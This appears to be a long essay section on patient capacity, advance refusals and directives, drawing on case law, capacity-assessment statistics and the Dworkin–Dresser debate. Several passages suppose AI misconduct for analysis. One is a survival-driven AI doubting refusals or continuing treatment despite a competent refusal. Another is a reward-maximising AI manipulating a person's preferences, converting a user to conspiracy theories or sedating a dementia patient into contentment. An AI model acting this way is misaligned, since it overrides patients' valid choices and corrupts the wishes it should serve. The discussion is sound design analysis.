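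### When a patient doesn't believe the doctors

Belief was once an explicit part of the English test. C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon gave him at best a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". But he agreed to have the dead tissue removed, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital wouldn't promise never to amputate, so he went to court.

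In *Re C*, Mr Justice Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. The Independent's *Law Report* records that he found that schizophrenia impaired C's general capacity, but did not find that C's understanding of the treatment was insufficient. He granted an injunction forbidding amputation, then or in the future, without C's written consent.

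C nearly failed the second stage. According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, an outside expert testified that C did not really believe what the doctors told him. The expert couldn't tell whether this came from C's illness, ordinary conviction or both. Thorpe read the evidence generously and found that C believed the information "in his own way".

C's psychiatrist thought he lacked capacity. Thorpe rejected her evidence partly because nobody had told her that the risk had fallen after the smaller operation, and he thought her belief that C would soon die had affected her judgement of C's capacity. She was presumably trying to be fair, whereas an AI rewarded for keeping C alive would have a much stronger incentive to make the same mistake.

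The 2005 Act doesn't mention belief, but the courts reintroduced it. In a 2007 case, a judge reasoned that someone who doesn't believe a piece of information doesn't really understand it and can't use or weigh it. Later courts took this to mean that patients must believe their doctors.

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare incurable disease. She had been on a ventilator for a year, fully conscious and able to talk through a voice box. Her doctors said she was dying and wanted to move her to palliative care, which aims at comfort. She wanted a chance at an experimental treatment in North America, and said she wanted to "die trying to live". In August 2023 a judge ruled that she lacked the capacity to decide because she didn't believe what the doctors told her. She died five weeks later.

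Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 they won. The Court of Appeal held that the law doesn't separately require patients to believe the information they are given. Disbelief may show that a patient can't understand or weigh the information, but it doesn't always. The 2007 ruling had misread an earlier judgment, in which disbelief was only a possible sign of incapacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* reproduces the main passages of Lady Justice King's judgment. She didn't decide whether Thirumalesh would have passed the correct test. The trial judge had also rejected the psychiatrists' evidence without giving good enough reasons, so the finding of incapacity was overturned and the presumption of capacity applied instead.

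The psychiatric evidence shows the risk of assessing capacity from records. One of the psychiatrists wrote his first report without meeting Thirumalesh, because she refused to speak to him. He concluded that she lacked capacity, based on her age and on research about long stays in intensive care. The Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024) recounts that he changed his mind after meeting her. By the time of the hearing, both psychiatrists thought that she had capacity and only the hospital trust disagreed, but the judge preferred the first report.

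Her case also differed from most in this subject because she wanted treatment and her doctors wanted to stop it. An AI with a survival goal would have agreed with her that treatment should continue, and might have been more willing to find her competent as a result. It should have reached the same finding if she had been asking to die.

Disbelief can still lead to a finding of incapacity. LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and diabetes, had severe gangrene in her fingers and toes. She thought the dead tissue was dirt she could wash off. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026) reports that she lacked capacity and that the judge authorised the surgery, giving substantial weight to her repeated statements that she didn't want to die. Unlike LE, C knew what he was refusing and preferred the risk of death to losing his leg.

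Even then, incapacity did not by itself justify the operation. Under the Act, whoever decides for a person must act in his best interests and consider his wishes, beliefs and values. Mr B, who also had a diseased foot, had refused amputation consistently for a year, partly on religious grounds. The judge visited him and found that he lacked capacity, but treated his beliefs as integral to him, according to an account from University Hospital Southampton, and ruled against forcing the operation. An AI that stopped considering a patient's wishes once he failed the test would have missed the evidence that decided this case.

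### When the hospital accepts the result and does nothing

Ms B's case was about whether anyone would act on a finding of capacity. A haemorrhage had left her paralysed from the neck down at 42, and she could breathe only with a ventilator. She asked the hospital to switch it off. On 10 and 11 April 2001, two psychiatrists found that she had capacity, and the staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. On 12 April one of the psychiatrists changed her report to say that Ms B lacked capacity, and the other then did the same.

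In August an independent psychiatrist found her competent. The hospital accepted this but wouldn't turn off the ventilator. It offered to reduce the machine's support over about three weeks, without painkillers, and she refused. The High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) describes the central issue as whether she was legally competent to decide, not what was best for her. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss ruled that she was competent and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully since August. The Independent's *Miss B* reports that Ms B received £100 in damages.

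The staff who had looked after her for a year did not want to end her life, and the court didn't require them to. Doctors who are unwilling to carry out a competent patient's wishes must find others who will, as a summary of the judgment explains. A designer could apply the same rule to an AI that may not switch off a ventilator, by requiring it to pass the request promptly to someone who can consider it. Otherwise, the AI could agree that she has capacity and still go on ventilating her for years.

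### Whether a riskier refusal needs more capacity

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the standard for capacity should rise with the risk. An assessor can fail to protect someone who lacks capacity from harm, or can override someone who has it. The first mistake is worse when the choice is more dangerous, so Buchanan and Brock would require more ability before letting such a choice stand. On this "sliding scale", a patient needs little capacity to refuse a vitamin tablet and a great deal to refuse a drug that would save his life.

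The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Re T* (1992). T, a young woman with no mental illness, had signed a refusal of blood transfusions under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, and may not have known that she could die without one. The court upheld the decision to transfuse her. Lord Donaldson said that doctors must consider whether a patient's capacity has fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance. *The Right to Choose* considers the result morally justified, but suggests that the court preferred paternalism to autonomy in a borderline case.

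Mark Wicclair and other philosophers object that danger and difficulty are different, since a fatal choice can be simple and a safe one very complicated. They argue that how much ability a person needs should depend on how hard the decision is to understand, not on how much other people will mind the result.

They also object that a sliding scale can let a person accept a treatment but not refuse it. Suppose an assessor could score the man with the infection at 6 out of 10 for decision-making, and that accepting the antibiotic requires a score of 4 while refusing it requires 8. He then has the capacity to accept it but not to refuse it. If people who fail the test are treated anyway, he gets the antibiotic whatever he says.

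Buchanan and Brock accepted this consequence. A defender might compare the decision to walking a tightrope. Taking away the net doesn't make the walk harder, but a trainer would want a more reliable walker before doing so. The comparison has some force, because people who can only just follow an explanation probably make more mistakes. But a walker who isn't ready can stay on the ground, whereas if a patient fails the test, someone puts a drug into his body. The sliding scale also fits awkwardly with the 2005 Act, which counts the consequences of deciding either way as relevant information, so a person needs to know much the same things to consent as to refuse.

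A more modest version keeps the required ability fixed and raises only the care that assessors take. Before leaving a man to die, they should spend longer with him, come back the next day and perhaps ask a colleague. This seems right to most people on both sides, and the extra checks can also show that he does have capacity. (What to do if he is still a borderline case after all that is a further problem.)

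The stronger version is dangerous for an AI whose requirement to keep a person alive ends when that person is capable of deciding and refuses. It narrows the exception in the cases where the exception matters most, so the designer has put part of the survival goal back in through the test.

Hospitals produce some of this asymmetry without a theory that calls for it. Kotze and Roos note a suggestion that clinicians presume capacity when a patient accepts the proposed treatment. Clinicians may therefore never assess a confused patient who agrees to everything, though they would probably assess a clear-headed one who refuses. An AI could avoid this by also checking the capacity of some of the people who agree.

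### Support instead of tests

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) raises a more basic objection. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that tests like the English one discriminate, because disabled people are the ones who have to take them and who lose the right to decide if they fail. It wants states to help people make their own decisions instead of letting others decide for them. If nobody can work out what a person wants even after significant efforts, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of his will and preferences rather than their view of his best interests.

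A delirious man is the obvious counterexample. Suppose he asked for the antibiotic yesterday and today screams that the nurse is poisoning him. Patient explanation will not clear his head before the infection kills him, and treating today's scream as his decision would do little to respect him. The committee could answer that yesterday's request is the best interpretation of what he wants. But somebody would then have to decide that his words today don't express his will, and that looks a lot like a capacity test.

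Vossberg and colleagues describe a compromise, proposed by Scholten, Gather and Vollmann, in which the patient gets every useful kind of support before anyone assesses him, so the test measures what he can do with help. The 2005 Act's rule about practicable steps already requires something like this.

There is little evidence that support works. Vossberg and colleagues interviewed 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 30 without it. Those with the disease averaged 5.08 out of 6 for understanding, compared with 5.50 for the others, and the groups didn't differ significantly on the other three abilities. Half of the patients also saw a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effects and the drug in its box. These aids made no significant difference, but with 15 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Vossberg and colleagues also cite a study that found a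 link between better understanding and having the information explained again aloud.

An AI is well suited to helping a patient understand a decision, since it can explain pneumonia repeatedly, at any hour, without getting irritable. But each explanation is also a chance to steer the patient. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) raises a similar worry about a bill on assisted dying, that helping someone to be able to decide could become, even inadvertently, helping them to reach a particular decision.

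### How often assessors get it wrong

*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reviewed 43 high-quality studies. Among healthy older people, 2.8% lacked the capacity to make a treatment decision. The figure was 26% among hospital inpatients on general medical wards, 44% in nursing homes and 68% among people with learning disabilities. The review left out people with severe mental illness.

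Clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity, as determined by forensic or expert psychiatric evaluation. When they did judge someone incapable, their judgement was fairly strong evidence. The positive likelihood ratio was 7.9, meaning that clinicians judged patients incapable 7.9 times as often when they lacked capacity as when they had it.

That ratio doesn't give the chance that a particular patient lacks capacity, because the chance also depends on how common incapacity is among people like him:

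odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

In a group of 1,000 healthy older people, of whom 28 lack capacity, clinicians would correctly identify about 12 of the 28 at the review's rates, and would wrongly judge about 52 of the other 972 incapable. Only about 12 of the 64 people they judged incapable, or 19%, would actually lack capacity.

Among 1,000 medical inpatients, of whom 260 lack capacity, the same clinicians will correctly identify about 109 and wrongly judge that about 39 others lack capacity, so 74% of their findings of incapacity are right. They will also miss about 151 people who can't make the decision, roughly one in six of everyone they judge to have capacity.

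Formal tools can give a more informative result than yes or no. The Aid to Capacity Evaluation, for example, is a structured interview that ends in one of four grades. Junior doctors and senior medical students tried it on 100 patients, and two independent experts also assessed each patient. The chances below combine the likelihood ratio for each grade in that trial with the two base rates.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Chance of incapacity, healthy older person | Chance of incapacity, medical inpatient |
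|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's judgement: incapable | 7.9 | 19% | 74% |
| Aid to Capacity Evaluation: definitely incapable | 20 | 37% | 88% |
| Probably incapable | 6.1 | 15% | 68% |
| Probably capable | 0.39 | 1% | 12% |
| Definitely capable | 0.05 | 0.1% | 2% |

Even a result of "definitely incapable" is more likely to be wrong than right for a healthy older person. If an AI tested every climber before a trip, most of those who failed would be able to decide. This is a better reason not to test climbers than people's admiration for them.

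These percentages are imprecise. The likelihood ratio of 7.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 13, so the 74% for inpatients could be from 49% to 82%. That figure is also for typical inpatients, and a man who refuses a life-saving drug isn't one. In the trial of the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which excluded patients who were clearly capable and consenting, 37% of the patients lacked capacity.

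Experts are also an imperfect standard, because they disagree with each other. When experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people, they agreed about capacity 98% of the time. For 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, they agreed 56% of the time, not much better than tossing coins. They all watched the same tapes, so differences in interviewing can't explain the disagreement. Kotze and Roos are more optimistic, citing a review that found fair reliability in capacity assessments of psychiatric patients.

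Assessors can disagree about whether a person has capacity, as they did with a 72-year-old woman who had schizophrenia. An independent psychiatrist assessed her for a research project and found that she couldn't make decisions about care at the end of her life. She had said that she would want nothing done to prolong her life if she were very ill, but also that she would want resuscitation after a disabling stroke. She then developed terminal cancer, and her own psychiatrist, who knew her, judged that she did have capacity.

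The disagreement made no practical difference, because nobody proposed to treat her against her will. Kotze and Roos recommend asking early whether the result of a capacity assessment would change what anyone does. By that reasoning, an AI that can't override anyone has much less need to test capacity, though it might still need to know when to call for help.

*Examining ethical dilemmas that occur in everyday practice* (Forrow, 2008) describes a woman of 78 with early dementia who wanted to live but didn't believe she needed dialysis. Even if she had failed a capacity test and a guardian had authorised the treatment, staff would probably have thought it unsafe to give long-term dialysis to someone who was resisting. Her family couldn't persuade her, and she went home. She became badly short of breath, and six months later she was accepting dialysis occasionally.

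### AI tools that assess capacity

In *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence*, Economou and Kontos (2023) proposed a system that would analyse how people explain their wills and advise a human expert, but they had no test data. They also recognised that the system would not work for people with language disorders, because someone who has lost language after a stroke may still reason well.

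In *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*, Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026) went further and tested a model on real hospital records. They knew of no earlier AI model of capacity in older emergency patients. The records covered 51,195 people aged 65 or over who came to a Boston emergency department between 2008 and 2019. The model used information such as vital signs, urgency, arrival by ambulance and the patient's main complaint, which ChatGPT sorted into categories. It was meant to pick out patients for a clinician to assess properly, and the researchers capped its alerts at 15% of patients.

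They then checked it against 284 patients whose status three clinicians had agreed on.

| | Clinicians: lacks capacity | Clinicians: has capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 37 | 7 |
| Model raised no alert | 97 | 143 |

When the model raised an alert, it was right 84% of the time, but it missed 97 of the 134 patients who lacked capacity (72%). Clinicians missed 58% in the review by Sessums and colleagues. The 84% is high partly because almost half of the people in this sample lacked capacity. The model's positive likelihood ratio was 5.9, so about 68% of its alerts would be right among inpatients, 26% of whom lack capacity, and about 15% among healthy older people.

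The standard of comparison was weak too. Nobody interviewed the patients. The clinicians read 2,000 old charts and agreed on only 708, and the researchers dropped the other 1,292 from the accuracy tests. Those were presumably the hard cases, where doctors would most like help. The clinicians also based their labels partly on the same vital signs and complaints that the model used. The category of the complaint matched the final label in 705 of the 708 agreed cases. Sandlin and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and describe their target as a stand-in for capacity.

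The model therefore measured none of the four abilities. It detected that a patient had arrived by ambulance and seemed confused, which is a good reason for a nurse to go and talk to him. It couldn't have distinguished the man with the rumour from the man with the religious objection, since both might walk in with the same fever and the same complaint. An AI that holds a conversation might do better, and one campaigner has proposed an on-screen avatar to test people before they use an assisted-death device. Anyone who builds such a system will need to compare it with careful bedside assessments, including cases where the assessors disagree.

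## Decisions made in advance

If assessors find that the man with the infection can no longer decide about the antibiotic, someone else has to decide, unless he decided in advance. Suppose he expected this and, on the first day, while still clear-headed, wrote on a sheet of paper that he wanted no medicine whatever happened. On the third day he is delirious, and his care robot has both the paper and the tablets.

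### Four kinds of instruction

His note is a refusal. In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal binds doctors as if the patient were refusing at that moment with full capacity. A robot can comply with the note by leaving the tablets in the packet.

A request asks for treatment. The retired teacher might write that if she gets pneumonia again, she wants every antibiotic there is. English doctors don't have to obey her, because nobody can insist on treatment that clinicians consider futile or inappropriate, but whoever decides for her must take her request into account. An AI with a survival goal has reason to reverse the law's priorities, since it does better by following every request for treatment and doubting every refusal. (Advance requests for euthanasia are a separate problem.)

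People can also appoint a surrogate, in England usually through a lasting power of attorney. The attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the patient expressly granted that power. Unlike a written refusal, an attorney can respond to events that nobody foresaw. A patient can use both, but giving an attorney power over a treatment cancels an earlier refusal of it, while a refusal made afterwards binds the attorney.

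In a self-binding directive, a person asks others to override their later refusal. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask her family to get her into hospital at the first signs of mania, even if she tells them to leave her alone. She writes the directive expecting to be awake and objecting when her family follows it.

### What makes a refusal binding in England

The barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, goes through the English rules in detail. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors only if all of these are true:

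1. The author was at least 18 and had capacity when making it.
2. It is in writing, and the author signed it or had someone else sign it in their presence.
3. The author signed or acknowledged the signature in front of a witness, who signed too.
4. It includes a statement that it applies even if life is at risk.
5. The author now lacks the capacity to decide about the treatment.
6. The treatment is one that the author specified, and any circumstances the author specified have come about.
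7. There are no reasonable grounds to think that something has happened which the author didn't foresee and which would have changed the decision.
8. The author hasn't withdrawn it while capable, given an attorney power over the same treatment since, or done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining a fixed decision.

If the man wrote his note alone in bed, it isn't binding because no one witnessed it. Whoever decides in his best interests must still consider his wishes, and Ruck Keene thinks a document like this can practically settle the matter when its only fault is technical. A robot that finds no witness should therefore consider the wishes in the note before giving him the tablets.

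Most of the list reduces to four checks that an AI would have to make, or have someone make for it.

| Check | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did he make this document himself, freely, and in the right form? | The witness, a dated copy with his family doctor |
| Capacity at signing | Is there any real reason to doubt that he could decide then? | A note from someone who assessed him at the time |
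| Scope | Did he mean this treatment, in this situation? | His wording, and a reliable prognosis |
| Later revocation | Has he withdrawn it, handed the decision to someone else, or acted against it? | Records, relatives, what he has said and done since |

English courts have had trouble with all four. Mr Justice Poole (2025) decided *Re AB*, the case of a 43-year-old man who had suffered severe brain damage in a cardiac arrest. About a month earlier, he had apparently signed a "Living Will" refusing life-sustaining treatment after a bad brain injury, but nobody showed it to his doctors for nearly four months. His family said it was fake or that he had signed it under someone's influence. They pointed out that the style wasn't his and that his pet name for his grandmother was wrong. Two witnesses said they had helped with the wording and watched him sign. Poole held that the refusal was valid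 and applicable if genuine, and left the question of whether it was genuine for a later hearing. He advised anyone making such a document to give a copy to their family doctor, which also proves that it existed by a certain date. As more people use AI to draft their documents, arguments from style will carry less weight and an independent copy will matter more.

The second check was at issue in the case of E, a 32-year-old woman with extremely severe anorexia who had signed a refusal of life-prolonging treatment. The judge said that such a refusal needs clear evidence that the person who made it probably had capacity, and that a court shouldn't uphold it if the evidence is doubtful. Ruck Keene therefore recommends getting someone suitable to confirm capacity at the time, even though the Act doesn't require it and many people resent the idea. He adds that this rule doesn't entitle anyone to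 use spurious doubts to overturn a refusal because it makes them uncomfortable.

Whether AB's advance refusal of treatment applied depended on his prognosis. He had refused treatment only if he was unlikely to recover enough to live without full-time care, and unlikely to regain the ability to decide for himself. Staff at one hospital recorded that he had emerged from his disorder of consciousness, so the hospital trust thought his refusal didn't apply. An expert later told the court that he had never emerged and never would. An AI that checked his refusal against the hospital's notes would have made the same mistake.

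Reading an advance refusal literally can also be dangerous. XB, who had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes, made his refusal on a form downloaded from the internet. A professional had filled in a date in the box marked "valid until" without asking him. By the time the case reached court, he could no longer communicate a new decision. The day before that date, the judge ruled that XB had never meant to set a time limit. Software that treated it as an expiry date would have kept him alive against his wishes while he was still aware of it.

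People can revoke a refusal through their actions as well as their words. One woman's refusal of blood rested on her faith as a Jehovah's Witness, which she later gave up for Islam. In *Re PW* (2021), Poole decided that words and actions still count after someone has lost capacity, if they are clearly inconsistent with the refusal. He warned courts not to strain to find an inconsistency. That warning matters even more for a household AI, which may have recorded every remark a person made for three years. Almost anyone will have said something in that time that sounds like a change of mind.

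When the checks leave a doubt, English law favours treatment. Doctors may keep a patient alive while a court decides, and a doctor who continues treatment is liable only if satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants to get the answer right, because death is irreversible. But it also lets an AI with a survival goal keep treating the patient for as long as any doubt is unresolved. As with capacity assessments, the AI's designer should give the checks to somebody else. The checks also need a deadline, because doubts can last a long time. One hospital tube-fed Brenda Grant for 22 months against the terms of her refusal, and later paid her family £45,000.

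### Two refusals of blood

In 1979 a road accident in Ontario left Georgette Malette unconscious and bleeding badly. A nurse found a signed card in her purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor on duty, David Shulman, knew about the card but gave her transfusions when she got worse, and he continued after her daughter arrived and told him to stop. Malette recovered and sued him for battery.

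Shulman argued that he couldn't know whether the card still represented Malette's wishes, or whether she would have refused if she had understood that she was about to die. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal found no evidence for either doubt. She carried the card because she might one day be unable to speak, and her right to refuse didn't depend on a doctor first explaining the risks. She kept the $20,000 the trial judge had awarded her. Her card was undated and unwitnessed, so it wouldn't bind an English doctor today.

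Rosa Pindo Mulla prepared much more carefully. After Spanish doctors advised her to have surgery in 2017, she recorded her refusal of blood in an official register and in a power of attorney. In June 2018 she went into hospital in Soria with serious internal bleeding and signed a third refusal. The hospital sent her by ambulance to Madrid, where she expected to get treatment without blood.

While she was on the road, the Madrid doctors faxed a judge for instructions. They said she was a Jehovah's Witness who had verbally refused "all types of treatment". This was misleading, since she had refused only blood and had done so in writing three times. Within about an hour, the judge authorised whatever was necessary to save her life. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's commentary on the judgment, she was still fully conscious when she reached the operating theatre, but nobody told her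 about the order. She found out about the three transfusions the next day.

In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for private life, and awarded her €12,000. The court said that in an emergency, doctors must establish that the patient refused treatment freely, with capacity and knowing what that meant, and that the refusal is clear, covers the situation and represents the patient's current position. If they have reasonable grounds for doubt, they must make reasonable efforts to resolve it. If doubt remains, they should save the patient's life. The court left each country to decide whether advance directives bind doctors.

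What counts as a reasonable effort depends on the circumstances, and an AI changes them. Software connected to the register could have found Pindo Mulla's directive in seconds, so a hospital that has such software has much less excuse for not knowing about a directive. But the decisive error in her case was a bad summary, and summarising is a job hospitals are likely to give to AI. English judges have said that doctors should get a copy of the document itself and should rarely rely on a summary over the telephone. The same rule would suit an AI, which should pass on the patient's exact words. If the patient is awake, somebody should ask her what she wants.

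### Asking to be overridden

Unlike Malette and Pindo Mulla, who wanted their earlier decisions to hold when they couldn't speak, someone who makes a self-binding directive wants her decision to hold even when she later objects to it.

Bipolar disorder suits this kind of directive better than most illnesses. People who have it often lose capacity during mania and then regain it, so they know from experience what they are planning for. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 932 people with the condition in Britain. Of these, 88% wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had never done so. People who had experienced compulsory treatment, and people who trusted mental health services, were more likely to be interested in binding themselves. Younger people and those who distrusted the services were more likely to want to refuse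 all medication. Only about 6% of the people on the charity mailing list used for the survey responded, so it probably overstates enthusiasm. Gergel and colleagues (2021) later analysed written comments from 565 respondents to the same survey and found that 82% endorsed self-binding, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

Hindley and colleagues describe a model in which the patient, a clinician who knows her, and her family or friends write a personalised test of capacity. For one woman, the signs that she has lost capacity might be three nights without sleep and a sudden plan to sell the house. When the signs appear, the others can act before she loses her savings or her job.

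English law doesn't support advance refusals very well. A patient under compulsory psychiatric treatment generally can't use one to block medication, though she can usually block electroconvulsive therapy outside an emergency. She also can't prevent her own later behaviour from invalidating a refusal. E had written that nobody should take contrary behaviour as a change of decision, and the judge would have struck that sentence out. In *Re PW*, Poole held that a woman couldn't enforce a term keeping her refusal in force until she revoked it in writing.

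An AI could watch for the warning signs a patient chose in advance. *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* (Mouchabac, Adrien et al., 2021) cites research in which patients with psychiatric directives had roughly half as many coercive interventions over two years as patients without them. It also suggests using data from a patient's phone, such as how much she moves and communicates, to detect a relapse early. But a burst of messages can come from mania or from a new relationship. And a patient who agreed that her sister could act after three sleepless nights hasn't agreed that software may act on a pattern it found itself.

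Within those limits, her directive is a good answer to the charge of hard paternalism. She has agreed to the arrangement, whereas Gerald Dworkin had to imagine what rational people would agree to. When she recovers, she can say whether she wants to keep it.

### Margo

A patient with dementia will not recover, so nobody can go back and ask which of her wishes she stands by.

In 1991 a medical student named Andrew Firlik described a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day. She painted the same simple shapes again and again and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

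The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (no relation to Gerald) added a hypothetical to Margo's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that years earlier, while she had full capacity, Margo signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she ever developed Alzheimer's. She now has pneumonia, which an antibiotic would cure.

Dworkin thought that respecting her autonomy meant following the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, which are in enjoying things, like the sandwiches, from *critical interests*, which are in living a life that one judges to be good. A person can care about critical interests without feeling anything. A scientist who wants her life to have been one of independence and thought can reasonably believe that ten years of contented confusion would spoil it. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so Dworkin thought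 the decision she made when she could should stand. He allowed that there might be good reasons to save Margo anyway, but insisted that doing so would violate her autonomy.

The American law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that many people don't try to give their lives a shape. They take each day as it comes, so a pleasant life with dementia would not spoil their lives. She added that people who sign directives tend to know little about dementia and rarely discuss the document with anyone who could correct them. She also argued that Margo now has an interest in going on living, while the values that would let her die no longer mean anything to her.

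Dresser's first point is weaker than it looks, because people who live from day to day are less likely to sign such a document. Her second is stronger, but a designer can do something about it. An AI that helps someone write a directive could make sure that, before signing, she meets both people like Margo and people with dementia who are frightened and miserable. More information would not resolve Dresser's third point. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska strengthened that point in 1999 by arguing that many people with moderate Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely enjoy them. Someone who takes pride in helping the nurses still has critical interests of a sort, based on what she values now.

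A more radical argument is that Margo never signed the directive. On one view of personal identity, which Derek Parfit did much to develop, a person survives over time through connections of memory, intention and character. If dementia breaks enough of these connections, the woman who signed no longer exists and someone else lives in her body. The directive is then one person's instruction to let another die, and it has no authority.

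If dementia made Margo a new person, that person wouldn't be married to Margo's husband or own her savings, and Margo's children would be visiting a stranger. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that by the time so little continuity is left, it is doubtful whether the patient is still a person, so there is no second person whose rights the directive violates. Others, such as David DeGrazia, hold that each of us is a living human animal, which plainly survives dementia. People who sign these directives out of fear of dementia also assume that it will happen to *them*. The argument from identity seems too weak to cancel Margo's directive, but it helps explain why people feel less bound by it each year.

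The man with the infection is a much easier case. After three days of fever, he has no new settled values and no new life to enjoy, so nobody has to choose between his earlier interests and later ones.

### Which wants should an AI serve?

An AI that tries to do what Margo wants has to settle the same question as Dworkin and Dresser, and most AI training settles it by accident. Usually a designer gives the AI one fixed measure of what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues, whose comparison of eight rules for changeable people came up earlier, replace this with a measure that depends on the person's state of mind. They write it as

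R_θ(s, a, s′)

which is the score that someone in state θ gives to the result when the AI takes action a in situation s and s′ follows. The state θ includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the AI's own actions can change it. If no plan is best by the lights of every state the person could be in, they call the situation "normatively ambiguous".

Margo's pneumonia is a clear example, although they don't discuss dementia and the application here is invented. Say that death scores 0 for both versions of her, while living on with dementia scores −10 for the woman who signed and +10 for the woman who paints. Their eight definitions of a well-aligned AI then give these results:

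| Definition | Whose scores count | What the AI does for Margo |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment, as she then is | Treats her |
| Final reward | Hers at the end of the period | Treats her |
| Initial reward | Hers when the AI started | Lets her die if it started before the dementia, treats her if it started after |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | Treats her, since dementia would have changed her anyway |
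| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she changes | Depends on what would have happened without it |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Treats her if the benefit comes soon enough to count |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever version the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves things as they would have been without it |

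The directive is overridden under most of these definitions, though none of them involves weighing it against anything. This is because the woman who signed it is no longer there when outcomes are scored.

Initial reward can protect Margo's directive, but it also ignores any later change of mind, even one she makes while she has capacity. Suppose she volunteered in a dementia ward for two years after signing and came to think that life with dementia wasn't so bad. The AI would still use her original scores. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". English law avoids it by letting people withdraw a refusal at any time while they have capacity. The nearest equivalent in the table is a privileged reward that uses the last version of her who had capacity, with an exception if she later does something clearly inconsistent with her directive. Contentment alone probably wouldn't meet that exception.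 Poole held that AB's occasional smiles didn't contradict his refusal, though AB, unlike Margo, was barely conscious. If she asked for the medicine, the exception might well apply.

No option is cautious when a life is at stake, even under ParetoUD, which sounds the most cautious because it forbids the AI to make things worse for any version of her. When the AI does nothing, she lives if a nurse would give her the antibiotic and dies if nobody else would. ParetoUD therefore leaves the whole decision to whoever would have made it without the AI.

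ParetoUD also fails the woman with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after, and her admission to hospital could pass that test. But ParetoUD requires every version of her to agree, which gives the manic one a veto. One of the paper's examples is a milder form of self-binding, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger.

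Another drawback of a definition that follows present wishes is that the AI can change those wishes. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first and scores it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Under real-time reward, the AI's total is positive by the third theory, so it converts him. An AI caring for Margo under the same rule would earn more reward by making her easy to please. It might do that with music and company, or with a drug like the euphoride in Williamson's novel, and her contentment would then be poor evidence of what she wants.

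Carroll and colleagues use the same mathematics to describe a tired woman whose AI personal trainer nudges her until she has more energy and wants the nudges, which seems far less sinister. No formula can distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

Designers can at least ask the person how strictly to follow her directive. In a 1992 study, Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients what they would want if they developed advanced Alzheimer's, and how far doctors and relatives could depart from those wishes for the patient's own good. Of these patients, 39% wanted to give no leeway and 31% wanted to give complete leeway. An AI helping someone with a directive should ask her the same question about leeway, and it should describe Margo when it does.

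### How many people have directives, and how well others guess

Most people leave no instructions. Yadav and colleagues (2017) combined 150 American studies covering almost 800,000 people and found that 37% had some kind of advance directive. Among people with chronic illnesses, only 38% did. In Britain, about 4% had one, according to a 2013 poll for the charity Compassion in Dying.

People's wishes about the end of life are fairly stable, but they change enough that the date on a document matters. Auriemma and colleagues (2014) found 24 studies that had asked people the same questions more than once. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people changed their minds less than healthy older people did, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. This gives some support to the legal practice of giving refusals more weight.

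People don't always notice that their wishes have changed. When Sharman and colleagues (2008) questioned older adults twice, a year apart, about three-quarters of those whose wishes had changed mistakenly remembered holding their new view all along. Someone who makes this mistake sees no reason to update her directive. An AI that asked her again every year and showed her the old answers would help, provided it asked in the same neutral way whatever she had said before.

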